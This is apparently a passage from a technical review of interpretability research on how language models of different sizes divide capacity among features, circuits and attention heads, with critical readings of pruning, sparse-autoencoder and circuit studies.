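*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) compared pruning, which sets some of a trained model's weights to zero, with training a smaller model from the start. The study tested recall of facts from training separately from use of information in the prompt. Reducing the model's size by more than 30% substantially impaired factual recall. After a reduction of 60–70%, the models could still use information in the prompt, whether to find an answer in a long text or to learn a simple function from examples.

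This agrees with Merullo and colleagues' experiment, where removing weights hurt the model's answers from memory more than its answers about a supplied text. The experiment shows that the remaining 30–40% of the weights were enough for the tasks that used the prompt, but not that facts occupy most of the model. The full model might use many more weights for those tasks, with enough duplication to tolerate losing them. Facts may have little duplication, so that even a small loss does damage. Both functions could then use similar amounts of capacity and still fail after very different amounts of weight loss.

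The comparison with smaller trained models is better evidence about the effect of size. It suggests that models become competent at using the prompt while still fairly small, whereas factual recall keeps improving as they grow. The tasks were relatively simple, though, and harder uses of the prompt might also need a larger model.

### Memorized associations against instructions in the prompt

Some tests give a model a prompt that contradicts what it learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave models examples with the labels reversed, such as positive film reviews marked "negative". Small models mostly still labelled new reviews in the usual way, while the largest models often followed the reversed examples.

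*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test throughout the training of OLMo 3, a later generation of the OLMo family. On one set of film reviews, small models consistently kept to the usual labels, while large ones often followed the reversed labels. But models repeatedly switched between the two kinds of answer rather than improving steadily, even after trillions of tokens.

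In the clearest example, the arithmetic problems in the test prompt had the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The next problem broke the sequence, so the model had to calculate the answer instead of continuing the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks remained stable over training.

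Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. A single training step hardly changed the answers, so the switching between snapshots was not just a momentary fluctuation. Averaging the weights of five snapshots reduced the switching but did not stop it. They propose that general mechanisms compete for limited capacity with simpler ones that the model learned early, and that recent training data determines which dominate. In a small experiment, they selected training data that favoured either calculation or pattern-matching, and the model settled into the corresponding behaviour.

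That experiment is stronger evidence for the role of data than for the role of capacity. A model could store both mechanisms and change only which one controls its answer. The rapid recovery fits this explanation, because 20 billion tokens are less than 1% of what the model had already seen, which seems like little training for rebuilding a lost skill. Wen and colleagues did not measure the mechanisms inside the model, so they couldn't tell whether either one had gained or lost weights.

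The switching also makes it risky to compare model sizes at a single point in training. Someone who tested only the snapshot at 2.19 trillion tokens would have concluded that a 32-billion-parameter model could not do the task at all.

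## Features in trained models of different sizes

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers how much capacity a mechanism uses, so some compare the features inside models of different sizes. Models of different widths have no neurons or directions in common, so researchers have to look for a chosen feature separately in each model, test one model's features on the others, or train a new dictionary for every model.

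### Neurons for chosen features

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for more than 100 chosen features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included parts of speech, capital letters, programming languages and people's occupations. For each feature and layer, they trained simple classifiers on only *k* of the MLP's neurons, lowering *k* from 256 to 1. If a classifier still works with *k* = 1, a single neuron tracks the feature closely.

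On average, larger models represented a feature with fewer neurons, but this varied by type of feature. Facts about people and some features of context, such as the programming language of a file, had their own neurons only in larger models. Parts of speech and compound words used a similar number of neurons at every size. Gurnee and colleagues explain both results with the quantization model, in which a network learns common features before rare ones.

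Some of the simplest features, by contrast, were concentrated in fewer neurons in the smallest models. This may be because features split as models grow. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and emphasis in online posts. A classifier that detects all words in capitals would then need several neurons in the larger model instead of one.

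A feature can take up more capacity in a larger model even if it uses fewer neurons. Suppose a small model spreads a feature over ten neurons, each of which also helps represent 99 other features. If the features share each neuron's capacity equally, this one takes up a tenth of one neuron's capacity in total. If a larger model gives the feature its own neuron, the feature takes up ten times as much capacity.

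A feature could split into more neurons in a larger model and still take up a smaller share of the model's MLP neurons. The 70M model has about 12,000 MLP neurons and the 6.9B model has about 524,000, or about 43 times as many. A feature with one neuron in the smallest model would therefore have to split into about 43 neurons in the largest to keep the same share.

Gurnee and colleagues also zeroed a neuron that responded to French text in a 70M model and another in a 6.9B model. Loss on French rose by 8% in the 70M model but only 0.2% in the 6.9B model. The larger model evidently depends less on any one such neuron. It may have many others that respond to French, so the result doesn't show whether French takes up a larger or smaller part of the larger model.

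The comparison also slightly favors larger models because Gurnee and colleagues reported each model's best layer, and the 6.9B model has 32 layers while the 70M model has six.

### Testing one model's features on smaller models

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) identified features in Pythia-12B, the largest Pythia model, and looked for them in the nine smaller ones. They ran 26,074 multiple-choice exam questions through Pythia-12B and trained a sparse autoencoder on the vector at the end of each question. The autoencoder had 512 features, only one of which could be active per question. A language model labeled each feature, for example "Newton's Laws Applications", and they kept the features whose labels passed a check.

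To use this dictionary on a smaller model, they had to rotate that model's vectors into the larger model's space. For model *i*, they looked for the rotation

$$R_i = \arg\min_{R}\,\lVert X_i R - X_{12B}\rVert$$

where each row of $X_i$ is the model's vector for one question, and $X_{12B}$ contains the 12B model's vectors for the same questions.

Models with fewer than 200 million parameters activated less than 5% of the labelled features. The share rose by 93 percentage points between the 160M and 410M models, to about 95%, and hardly changed in larger models. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum capacity to store these concepts.

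The jump may instead show the size at which the rotation starts to work. As a check, they compared the similarities between pairs of questions in each rotated model with those in the 12B model. The correlation was only 0.34 for the smallest model and began to rise sharply at 410M, the size at which the features appeared. A small model could represent physics and law but arrange them in a way that no rotation can match to the 12B model. Gurnee and colleagues, who searched each model separately, found a French neuron even at 70M, though a language may be easier to represent than an academic subject.

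Sawmya and colleagues also applied the dictionary to earlier snapshots of the 12B model. Fewer than 3% of the features were active during the first 1,000 training steps, and more than 99% were active at the end, after 143,000. But the share fell by 32 percentage points between 20,000 and 30,000 steps, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have been reorganising its features, in which case a dictionary trained on the final snapshot would temporarily fail to detect them.

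The order in which subjects appeared is hard to explain by their frequency in the training text alone. Features related to business were already slightly active in models with 14 to 31 million parameters, perhaps because business terms are common in that text. But during the 12B model's training, business was among the last subjects to appear, along with history, biology and chemistry.

This method can't show a change in how models divide their capacity, because it finds only features that the largest model has. If a small model used much of its capacity for features that the 12B model lacks, the dictionary would not include them.

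### Features shared between languages

The clearest claim that one kind of feature makes up a larger share of features in larger models comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features across all layers. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but reproduces what the MLPs compute.

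The researchers first examined how the model gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as multilingual in this task, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the original prompt, which shows that these features affected its answers.

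To test how common such sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each layer, they recorded the set of features that were active anywhere in a paragraph (*A*) and in its translation (*B*), and calculated

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Overlap is the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in either. Unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages provided a baseline. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low in the early and late layers, where models convert tokens into concepts and back.

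Languages also shared more features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially languages with different scripts. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in the larger model. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that multilingual features make up "an increasing fraction of model representations with scale".

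This overlap is a share of the features active on particular texts. A small model might activate 100 shared features and 800 specific to one language, while a larger model activates 400 shared and 1,200 specific. The overlap would rise from 11% to 25%, even though the number of language-specific features also grew by half. The measure counts every active feature equally, however strong it is, so it doesn't show how much of the model's width or how many parameters the shared features use.

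Two models are too few to establish a trend. Lindsey and colleagues did not name the smaller model, so outsiders can't tell how much smaller it is or whether it was trained on the same mix of languages. More Chinese text in the larger model's training data could increase the overlap between languages even if size had no effect. A less accurate feature dictionary for the smaller model might also miss some of its shared features.

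In a later experiment, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that overlap also increased with the length of the text. This could have been an artefact, because a longer text gives irrelevant features more chances to become active in both languages. To check, they compared only the first sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, then only the last sentences. Overlap was usually higher for the last sentences, although they were on average no longer than the first. For unrelated paragraphs, overlap was lower for the last sentences than for the first.

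Jermyn and Gurnee tentatively conclude, in a preliminary result, that the model builds a fuller representation of a text's meaning as it processes more of the text. If this is right, a larger model might score higher partly because it represents a passage's meaning after fewer words. Comparing models at several text lengths could test this.

A better test of size would use a whole model family, which Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of feature dictionaries, allows for Google's Gemma 3 models. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used it to study whether the labels that a language model writes for features still fit when a text changes language, script or wording. It used dictionaries of 16,384 features at every layer of the 1B, 12B and 27B models, with about 10 to 20 features active at a time. Its breakdown of the effects of language, script and wording held at all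 three sizes, which suggests that the general pattern is stable. However, the study compared sizes only to check its own findings, and did not test whether the shared fraction grows with size.

### Counting features in models of different sizes

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) counted features in four models from two families. Its method finds the layer that most affects the prediction of each token, then trains a single dictionary on the vectors from those layers. A feature counted as interpretable if its activation exceeded 15 in at least four contexts within 10 million tokens of text.

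The number of interpretable features rose 32-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the parameters rose 16-fold. Zeng and colleagues conclude that larger models "genuinely contain more decomposable factors". However, they also gave each model a dictionary eight times its width, so larger models had more features available to count. Dividing by the width gives a different result for each definition of a feature:

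| Model | Width | Dictionary size | Interpretable features | Interpretable features per dimension | Features ever active per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 896 | 7,168 | 433 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 16,384 | 5,319 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 28,672 | 13,229 | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 14,022 | 3.4 | 7.8 |

Nearly every dictionary entry was active at least once, so the dictionary size puts the last column close to eight for every model. Interpretable features appear to become denser as models grow, but most of the increase comes from the smallest model's very low count.

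The fixed threshold of 15 may explain that low count. The method rescales every vector so that its squared length equals the model's width. If the dictionary's directions have length one, as is usual, a feature with an activation of 15 contributes 225 to the squared length, which is 25% of the total in the smallest model and 5.5% in the largest. A feature would therefore need a much larger share of the squared length to count as interpretable in the 0.5B model than in the 8B model.

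The number of interpretable features found also depends on the method. In Llama 3.2 1B, a standard autoencoder trained on one layer found 2,916, while ScopeSAE found 5,319 with a dictionary of the same size. Tripling ScopeSAE's training data raised its count by only 5%.

Gemma Scope 2 avoids one problem in comparing models of different sizes by offering the same dictionary sizes for every model. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of how unstable sparse autoencoders are, lists versions with about 16,000 and 262,000 features for all five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. With the dictionary size fixed, researchers could compare what fraction of each model's features belongs to each type.

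*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion, and found that many transcoder features are really individual neurons. Developers choose how many neurons a model has, so a count of transcoder features could partly reflect that choice instead of what the model learned.

### The geometry of representations

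Some researchers study how a model's vectors are arranged instead of counting features. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, May 2026) tested whether the distances between vectors reflect the directions that the output matrix uses to make predictions. It covered seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families. At its peak, the alignment was 9 to 24 standard deviations above that of random directions.

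During training, models with a width of 1,024 or less gradually lost this alignment in their late layers even as their loss improved, while models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it. In Pythia, the divide falls between the 410M and 1.0B models, one model size above the jump that Sawmya and colleagues found.

Xu attributed the difference to a trade-off over capacity. In the small models, a few dominant directions had rotated away from the directions the output matrix uses, and removing the dominant ones restored the alignment. The predictive structure was therefore present but masked, so the result doesn't show that small models use less capacity for it. The Pythia models also differ in training tokens per parameter, which could affect the result because the change develops during training.

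In November 2026, Xu revised the paper under a new title, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, and removed the claim about size from the main text. In the new version, Xu changes a model's final vector along the 5% of directions that the output matrix amplifies least. These changes move the output scores less than random changes of the same length do, but on average they alter the predicted probabilities several times as much.

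This happens because the differences between the leading candidates often lie along those directions. For example, after "She poured the milk into the", "cup" and "glass" may both be likely, and a small change can determine which one ranks higher. The effect appeared in all ten models, which ranged from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. Distances between vectors can therefore fail to reflect what matters for prediction, which is a reason to doubt the earlier measure.

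Other measures of geometry have not produced a simple trend with size either:

- *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) trained 108 models similar to OLMo and measured their effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions over which the vectors spread. Batch size and weight decay strongly affected it, so models that differ in these settings may differ in geometry for reasons unrelated to size.
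- Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found three phases of geometric change during the training of OLMo and Pythia models. A measure taken at one training step could therefore catch two models in different phases.
- *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured how closely the distances between tokens resemble a branching tree. Size alone was a weak predictor, and its effect changed direction between kinds of text.

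One geometric result does concern shares directly. In a 2026 post, Guda describes removing the direction of the predicted token from each model's vectors and measuring how many of the remaining dimensions carry most of the variation between prompts. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction *i*, the effective number of dimensions is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

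The effective dimension equals 4 if the variance is spread evenly over four directions. Across 18 models with widths from 2,880 to 8,192, the leading group of directions had an effective dimension of about 4 in instruction-tuned models and 5 in base models, with no significant relationship to width. Four dimensions are 0.14% of the narrowest model's width and 0.05% of the widest's.

The effective dimension may have depended more on the prompts than on the models. The 224 short prompts were 14 questions with 16 variants each. With more varied prompts, the effective dimension rose to 13.6 on average. A wider model might make many distinctions that these 14 questions don't require, so the result shows only that models of different widths use about the same number of dimensions for the same small set of prompts.

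### Which features gain share

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) comes closest to measuring how the mix of features changes. It sorted dictionary features by type in three models of different sizes. The share of single-token features, which respond to one particular token, fell in larger models. It scaled as the −0.51 power of the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large had about a third of the share. The shares of features for parts of words and for concepts fell more slowly, and the share of features that respond to several unrelated things stayed about constant.

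The paper treats these trends as descriptive because it has only three models. Dictionary size also affects the share of single-token features. In GPT-2 Small, the share rose from 0.8% to 1.48% when the dictionary grew from 4 to 32 times the model's width. By the fitted trend, making the model about 3.3 times smaller would have the same effect. Single-token features are so rare that losing two thirds of them would free only about 1% of the dictionary.

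Features shared by several languages are therefore the best candidate for a kind whose share grows with model size, but the evidence comes from a comparison of two models. This evidence and the decline in single-token features modestly support the view that larger models abstract more. The decline in concept features is harder to reconcile with that view, as is splitting, which replaces a general feature with more specific ones.

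For most other kinds of features, researchers have shown no more than that larger models have more of them, or that a given feature becomes easier to find. Features for parts of speech and compound words use a similar number of neurons at every model size, so their share of all neurons probably falls. Features for facts and programming languages gain dedicated neurons as models grow, but no one has measured what fraction of all neurons they use. The same is true of reasoning and memorized text.

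Even a complete count of a dictionary's features by type would not show how much of the model's capacity each type uses, because a common feature with its own dimension and a rare one that shares dimensions with hundreds of others each count as one entry. To estimate each type's share of the model's width, researchers would also have to measure how much each feature overlaps with the rest, in comparable layers of every model in a family.

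## Circuits and attention heads in trained models of different sizes

Attention heads are easier to count than features, because a model's designers fix their number before training. Once researchers know which heads a task needs, they can divide the number of those heads by the total to get the task's share. Most studies of this kind find that larger models use the same algorithms as smaller ones, but with more heads. Their results differ on whether a circuit's share of the heads changes with model size, and whether its effect becomes concentrated in a few heads.

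### Two standard circuits

The induction circuit, which completed "Dursley" in an earlier example, works in three steps. Suppose token B followed token A earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds a record of the preceding token to each token's vector. B's vector now shows that A came before it.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second A looks for a token with that record and gives most of its attention to B.
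3. The same head copies B's identity into the current vector, which makes the model more likely to predict B.

The induction circuit works even on random tokens, since it only needs to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defined induction heads by this copying behaviour because the weights of large models are much harder to analyse. Later studies usually find induction heads by checking where each head attends in repeated random text.

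The indirect-object circuit completes sentences such as "After Mary and John got home, John handed a letter to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" appears twice. Subject-inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from "John". Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

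*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the indirect object identification circuit had 26 heads of seven kinds in GPT-2 Small, where researchers first described it. Those heads made up 18% of the model's 144, for one narrow task. Some were backups, which contribute more when researchers remove the main name movers. In GPT-2 Medium, about 78% of the circuit's most important heads also matter for another task, about the colours of objects.

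### The same steps with more components

Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Besides the indirect-object task, they used three others: choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, completing a date with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. They estimated how much each connection between components mattered, then kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

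The three steps of the indirect-object circuit explained most of the behaviour in every model from 160 million parameters up. The name-mover and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the answer. The main difference between models was that the 160M model's circuit had no duplicate-token heads. Individual heads changed roles during training, but the algorithm stayed the same. For example, one head in the 160M model became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one after about 30 billion.

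Models of different sizes learned these tasks after similar amounts of text. Induction heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens in most models, and name movers after 2 to 8 billion. Larger models did not always learn faster. On the indirect-object task, the 6.9B and 12B models learned at a pace closer to the 160M model's than to that of the models in between.

Tigges and colleagues see this timing as support for the quantization model, because all Pythia models were exposed to a given task equally often. The size of the circuits fits less well with that theory, which assumes that a skill uses the same number of parameters in every model. Larger models had more components in their circuits, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. All but the smallest models ended up performing about equally well, so the larger ones used more components for roughly the same result. Tigges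 and colleagues conclude that in these circuits more heads take on the same role as models grow, instead of each head becoming more specialized.

A correlation does not show how fast the circuits grew with model size. The 70M model has 54 heads and MLPs, while the 2.8B model has 1,056, so a circuit would need about 20 times as many components to keep the same share of the total. The correlations also use averages that include snapshots from early in training, before the models could do the tasks.

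Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the share of a model's connections used in a copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D" and later has to complete "A B C". After they removed connections that made little difference, the remaining circuit contained 30.9% of all connections in Pythia 70M but only 2.8% in Pythia 1.4B. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so the 1.4B model has about 57 times as many. Its circuit therefore had about five times as many connections as the 70M model's, despite the smaller share. The 1.0B model broke the trend at 9.1%, probably because it has only a third as many heads as the 410M model. Different sets of connections can do the same job, so these percentages describe only the circuits that this method found.

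### An early study of a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested whether circuit analysis worked on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads. They studied how it gives the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice exam. The 70B model chose the correct letter 68% of the time. A 7B model from the same family scored 26%, about chance, but reached 32% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers instead of the letters. The smaller model seems to have known some of the answers but been unable to match them to their letters.

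In the 70B model, 32 heads and 13 MLPs provided 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct answer's letter. Some heads attended to that letter and copied it. They worked partly by representing the answer's position in the list, but this explanation did not hold when random letters replaced A, B, C and D.

These 32 heads are 0.6% of the total. This figure is not comparable to the 18% for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small, because Lieberum and colleagues counted only components that act directly on the answer, while the 18% includes heads that supply information to other heads. The study also cannot show how the circuit's share changes with size, because the smaller models could not do the task. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard. That would fit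 the experiments in which only larger models learned rare tasks.

### The share of specialized heads

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Yongzhong Xu (2026) estimated what share of attention heads have an identifiable specialty. Xu ranked heads by how much their outputs varied between inputs over the course of training, then checked whether the top-ranked heads had a characteristic target, such as the previous token, the first token of the text or the token an induction head would choose. A head counted as specialized if it gave its target at least 30 times as much attention as an even spread would.

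By this rule, 27 of the 144 heads in Pythia 160M (18.8%) and 65 of the 384 in Pythia 410M (16.9%) were specialized. The number more than doubled, but the share barely changed. Xu concludes that the fraction of specialized heads is constant across model sizes.

The method made this result likely. Xu classified only the top 30 heads in the smaller model and the top 80 in the larger one. Both cut-offs are 20.8% of the model's heads, so neither share could be higher than that. Most of the classified heads qualified, so both shares ended up just below the limit.

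A second rule, which had no such limit, counted every head that attended more to the induction target than to almost any random position. The share was 18.1% in the 160M model and 18.5% in the 410M model. Xu treats this as independent confirmation, but the two rules count largely different heads. The first rule classified only two heads as induction heads in the smaller model and one in the larger. The second rule also gave very different shares for other models: 25.8% for Pythia 1.0B, 4.7% for OLMo 1B and 27.3% for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 billion active parameters. Xu accepts that the fraction is not universal.

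Xu also identified the heads with the strongest induction behaviour, 11 in Pythia 410M and three in Pythia 1.0B. Removing them together eliminated all or nearly all of each model's success at induction. Xu infers that the circuit stays small instead of growing with the number of heads. Within Pythia, though, its share of heads hardly changed, at 2.9% in the 410M model and 2.3% in the 1.0B model. The larger model has fewer, wider heads, so its circuit is smaller by head count but slightly larger by combined width, at 768 dimensions compared with 704.

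These counts depend on the threshold too. With a looser threshold, the circuit in Pythia 1.0B had 11 heads, or 8.6% of the total. The test was also fragile, because the intact model predicted the right token only about 4% of the time. In one control, removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers raised the model's accuracy to 36%, and Xu could not find a consistent explanation.

### Does architecture matter more than size?

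*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that how concentrated a model's circuits are depends more on the design of its attention than on its size. An attention head uses each token's key to compute how relevant the token is, and copies information from the token's value. Every head in Pythia has its own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which groups of six or seven heads share them.

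Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. The table gives the number of removals, using facts that every model in the family knew:

| Model | Total heads | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
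| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The smallest Pythia model could not do the induction task at all. From the smaller to the larger of the other two, the number of heads removed rose for every task, but the share of heads removed fell, from 5.7% to 2.7% for induction and from 13% to 9% for factual recall. The trend for factual recall also depends on which facts are tested. When Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it knew, the three Pythia models needed 135, 36 and 4 removals.

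The difference between the families is much larger than any difference within them, but part of it may come from how removals are counted. Removing a shared key and value affects every head in the group that shares them. If the six removals for induction in Qwen2.5 7B each affected a different group, they disrupted 42 heads, or 5.4% of the total, which would be a larger share than in Pythia 6.9B.

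In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most damaging removals for both indirect objects and facts were in the first layer. All later layers build on that layer's output, so damage there could disrupt the model's processing in general instead of a particular circuit. This is more likely because the same layer was critical for two unrelated tasks. Venkatesh found that removing a random head from a middle layer did no harm, but did not report whether the damaged models could still predict ordinary text. In a 51-million-parameter model, Xu found that removing all 16 heads in the first layer raised the loss on simple stories from 1.7 to 4.0, while removing only the four that a retrieval task relied on raised it to 1.8.

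Venkatesh also reports that factual recall in Qwen2.5 suddenly comes to depend on a single head somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In one passage, Venkatesh writes that the 0.5B model needed eight removals, but gives the number as one in another passage and in the results table. If the correct number is one, the number of removals did not change with size. The remaining evidence is that damage to the first layer reduced accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model and by more than 90% in the larger two, but Venkatesh attributes these figures to removing the whole layer in one place and to removing a single shared head in another.

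Training could also explain the difference between the families. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families differ in data, vocabulary and training method, and that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models with and without it. The factual prompts differed too, with questions for Qwen2.5 and unfinished sentences for Pythia.

Other studies show that training can change how heads specialize even when the architecture stays the same. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) found that heads specialized for grammatical relations emerged in BERT, an older language model, as the training dataset grew. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a way to train an existing model further so that a smaller circuit carries out a given behaviour, while keeping the model's outputs close to the original's. A model family trained on more data,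 or in a different way, could therefore have more concentrated circuits whatever its attention design.

### Heads that use the prompt

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied attention heads that find information in a long text. They hid a short sentence in the text and asked the model a question that required repeating it. For each word the model wrote, they checked whether a head's strongest attention was on the same word in the hidden sentence. They called a head a retrieval head if this happened for at least 10% of the sentence's words on average.

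About 3% to 6% of heads qualified as retrieval heads in every model tested, from 6 to 34 billion parameters, although the total number of heads varied widely. This suggests that the number of retrieval heads grows roughly in proportion to the total. But only two comparisons were between models of different sizes in the same family, and the share could double and still stay within the 3% to 6% range. The number of strongest heads, those active in every test, also varied between models of similar size. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had 12, while a 6-billion-parameter Yi model had 36.

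Removing the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the heads in a typical model, brought every model's retrieval score below 50%, while removing random heads did much less damage. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, removing retrieval heads also hurt answers about a supplied document and answers that required written reasoning, but had little effect when the model answered exam questions immediately from memory. This agrees with the pruning experiments, in which factual recall and use of the prompt failed at different points.

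Other heads help a model perform a task that the prompt demonstrates with examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. To find the function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts that demonstrated a task, such as giving a word's opposite. They then inserted this average into prompts with shuffled example answers. If the correct answer became more likely, the head had supplied information about the task.

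The researchers removed induction heads and function-vector heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the two kinds were about equally important for learning from examples. In larger models, removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, and the gap grew with model size. Above a billion parameters, removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random heads, as long as the researchers spared the top function-vector heads. In all but the smallest models, however, induction heads did more than function-vector heads to help the model predict later parts of a long text better than earlier ones.

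This is evidence that larger models rely on a different mechanism for the same ability. It doesn't show that function-vector heads take up a larger share, because Yin and Steinhardt defined each kind as the top 2% of heads by score. That is one head in Pythia 70M and about 20 in Pythia 6.9B. The scores showed no matching trend with size. The highest function-vector scores were in Pythia 1.0B and 1.4B, which have unusually wide heads for their size, so head width may also affect the scores.

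In Pythia, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Some of the shift between mechanisms therefore comes from existing heads changing roles and does not require additional heads.

### One circuit in four Qwen3 models

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced a similar ability in more detail. Their prompts contained example sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, followed by a new sentence to label. At each label, "writer" heads store the kind of sentence that came before it. "Reader" heads then find the labels whose stored kind matches the new sentence and copy them. The readers work like induction heads that match a category instead of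 a particular token. "Brake" heads counteract the model's tendency to favour the most recent label.

Gao and Gao found readers and brakes in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They removed each head in the later layers separately and counted it if its effect was distinguishable from zero:

| Qwen3 model | Heads tested | Readers | Brakes | Drop in the model's preference for the right label after removing the top reader |
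|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 288 | 70 (24%) | 13 (5%) | 22% |
| 1.7B | 288 | 48 (17%) | 13 (5%) | 18% |
| 4B | 640 | 89 (14%) | 56 (9%) | 18% |
| 8B | 640 | 103 (16%) | 32 (5%) | 15% |

The number of readers mostly rose with model size, while their share fell or stayed level. Between the 1.7B and 8B models, the number of readers and their combined effect both more than doubled, while the average effect per head hardly changed. The larger model depended less on any one reader. The exact counts are uncertain because whether a weak head counts as a reader depends on how noisy the measurements are.

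Qwen3 uses grouped-query attention, so these results also bear on Venkatesh's claim that this design concentrates circuits in one or two heads. In the 4B model, 89 readers contributed and none dominated. The circuit looked more concentrated when Gao and Gao tested the shared values instead of individual heads, with three of the 72 groups in the relevant layers carrying about half of the information about which label was which.

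Gao and Gao also tested meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and swapped them so that the examples contradicted the words' meanings. The 0.6B model was evenly split between following the examples and the meanings, while the 8B model favoured the examples by nearly three to one. This matches the earlier finding that larger models are better at following reversed labels. Both the readers and the heads that suppress the label's usual meaning had a stronger combined effect in larger models.

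The heads that suppress meaning are a rare case of a function whose share seems to grow with model size. They made up about 8% of the heads tested in the three smaller models and 12% in the 8B model. Nearly all of the increase comes from that one model, so establishing a trend would require testing larger models from the same family.

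## Whether the shifts can be measured reliably

A method can miss many of a model's features and still measure shares correctly if it misses the same fraction of each kind. If it misses a larger fraction of one kind than another, the shares will be wrong, and if that imbalance changes with model size, comparisons between sizes will be wrong too. Feature dictionaries and circuit searches, the two main methods, both have this problem. Measured storage has a different problem, since estimates of bits per parameter vary several-fold with the data and training.

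### Splitting and absorption

Researchers' choice of dictionary size affects which features a feature dictionary contains as well as how many. In a small dictionary, one feature might respond to every word that starts with L. A larger dictionary trained on the same model may have several narrower features instead, so a feature can split because the dictionary is larger as well as because the model is different.

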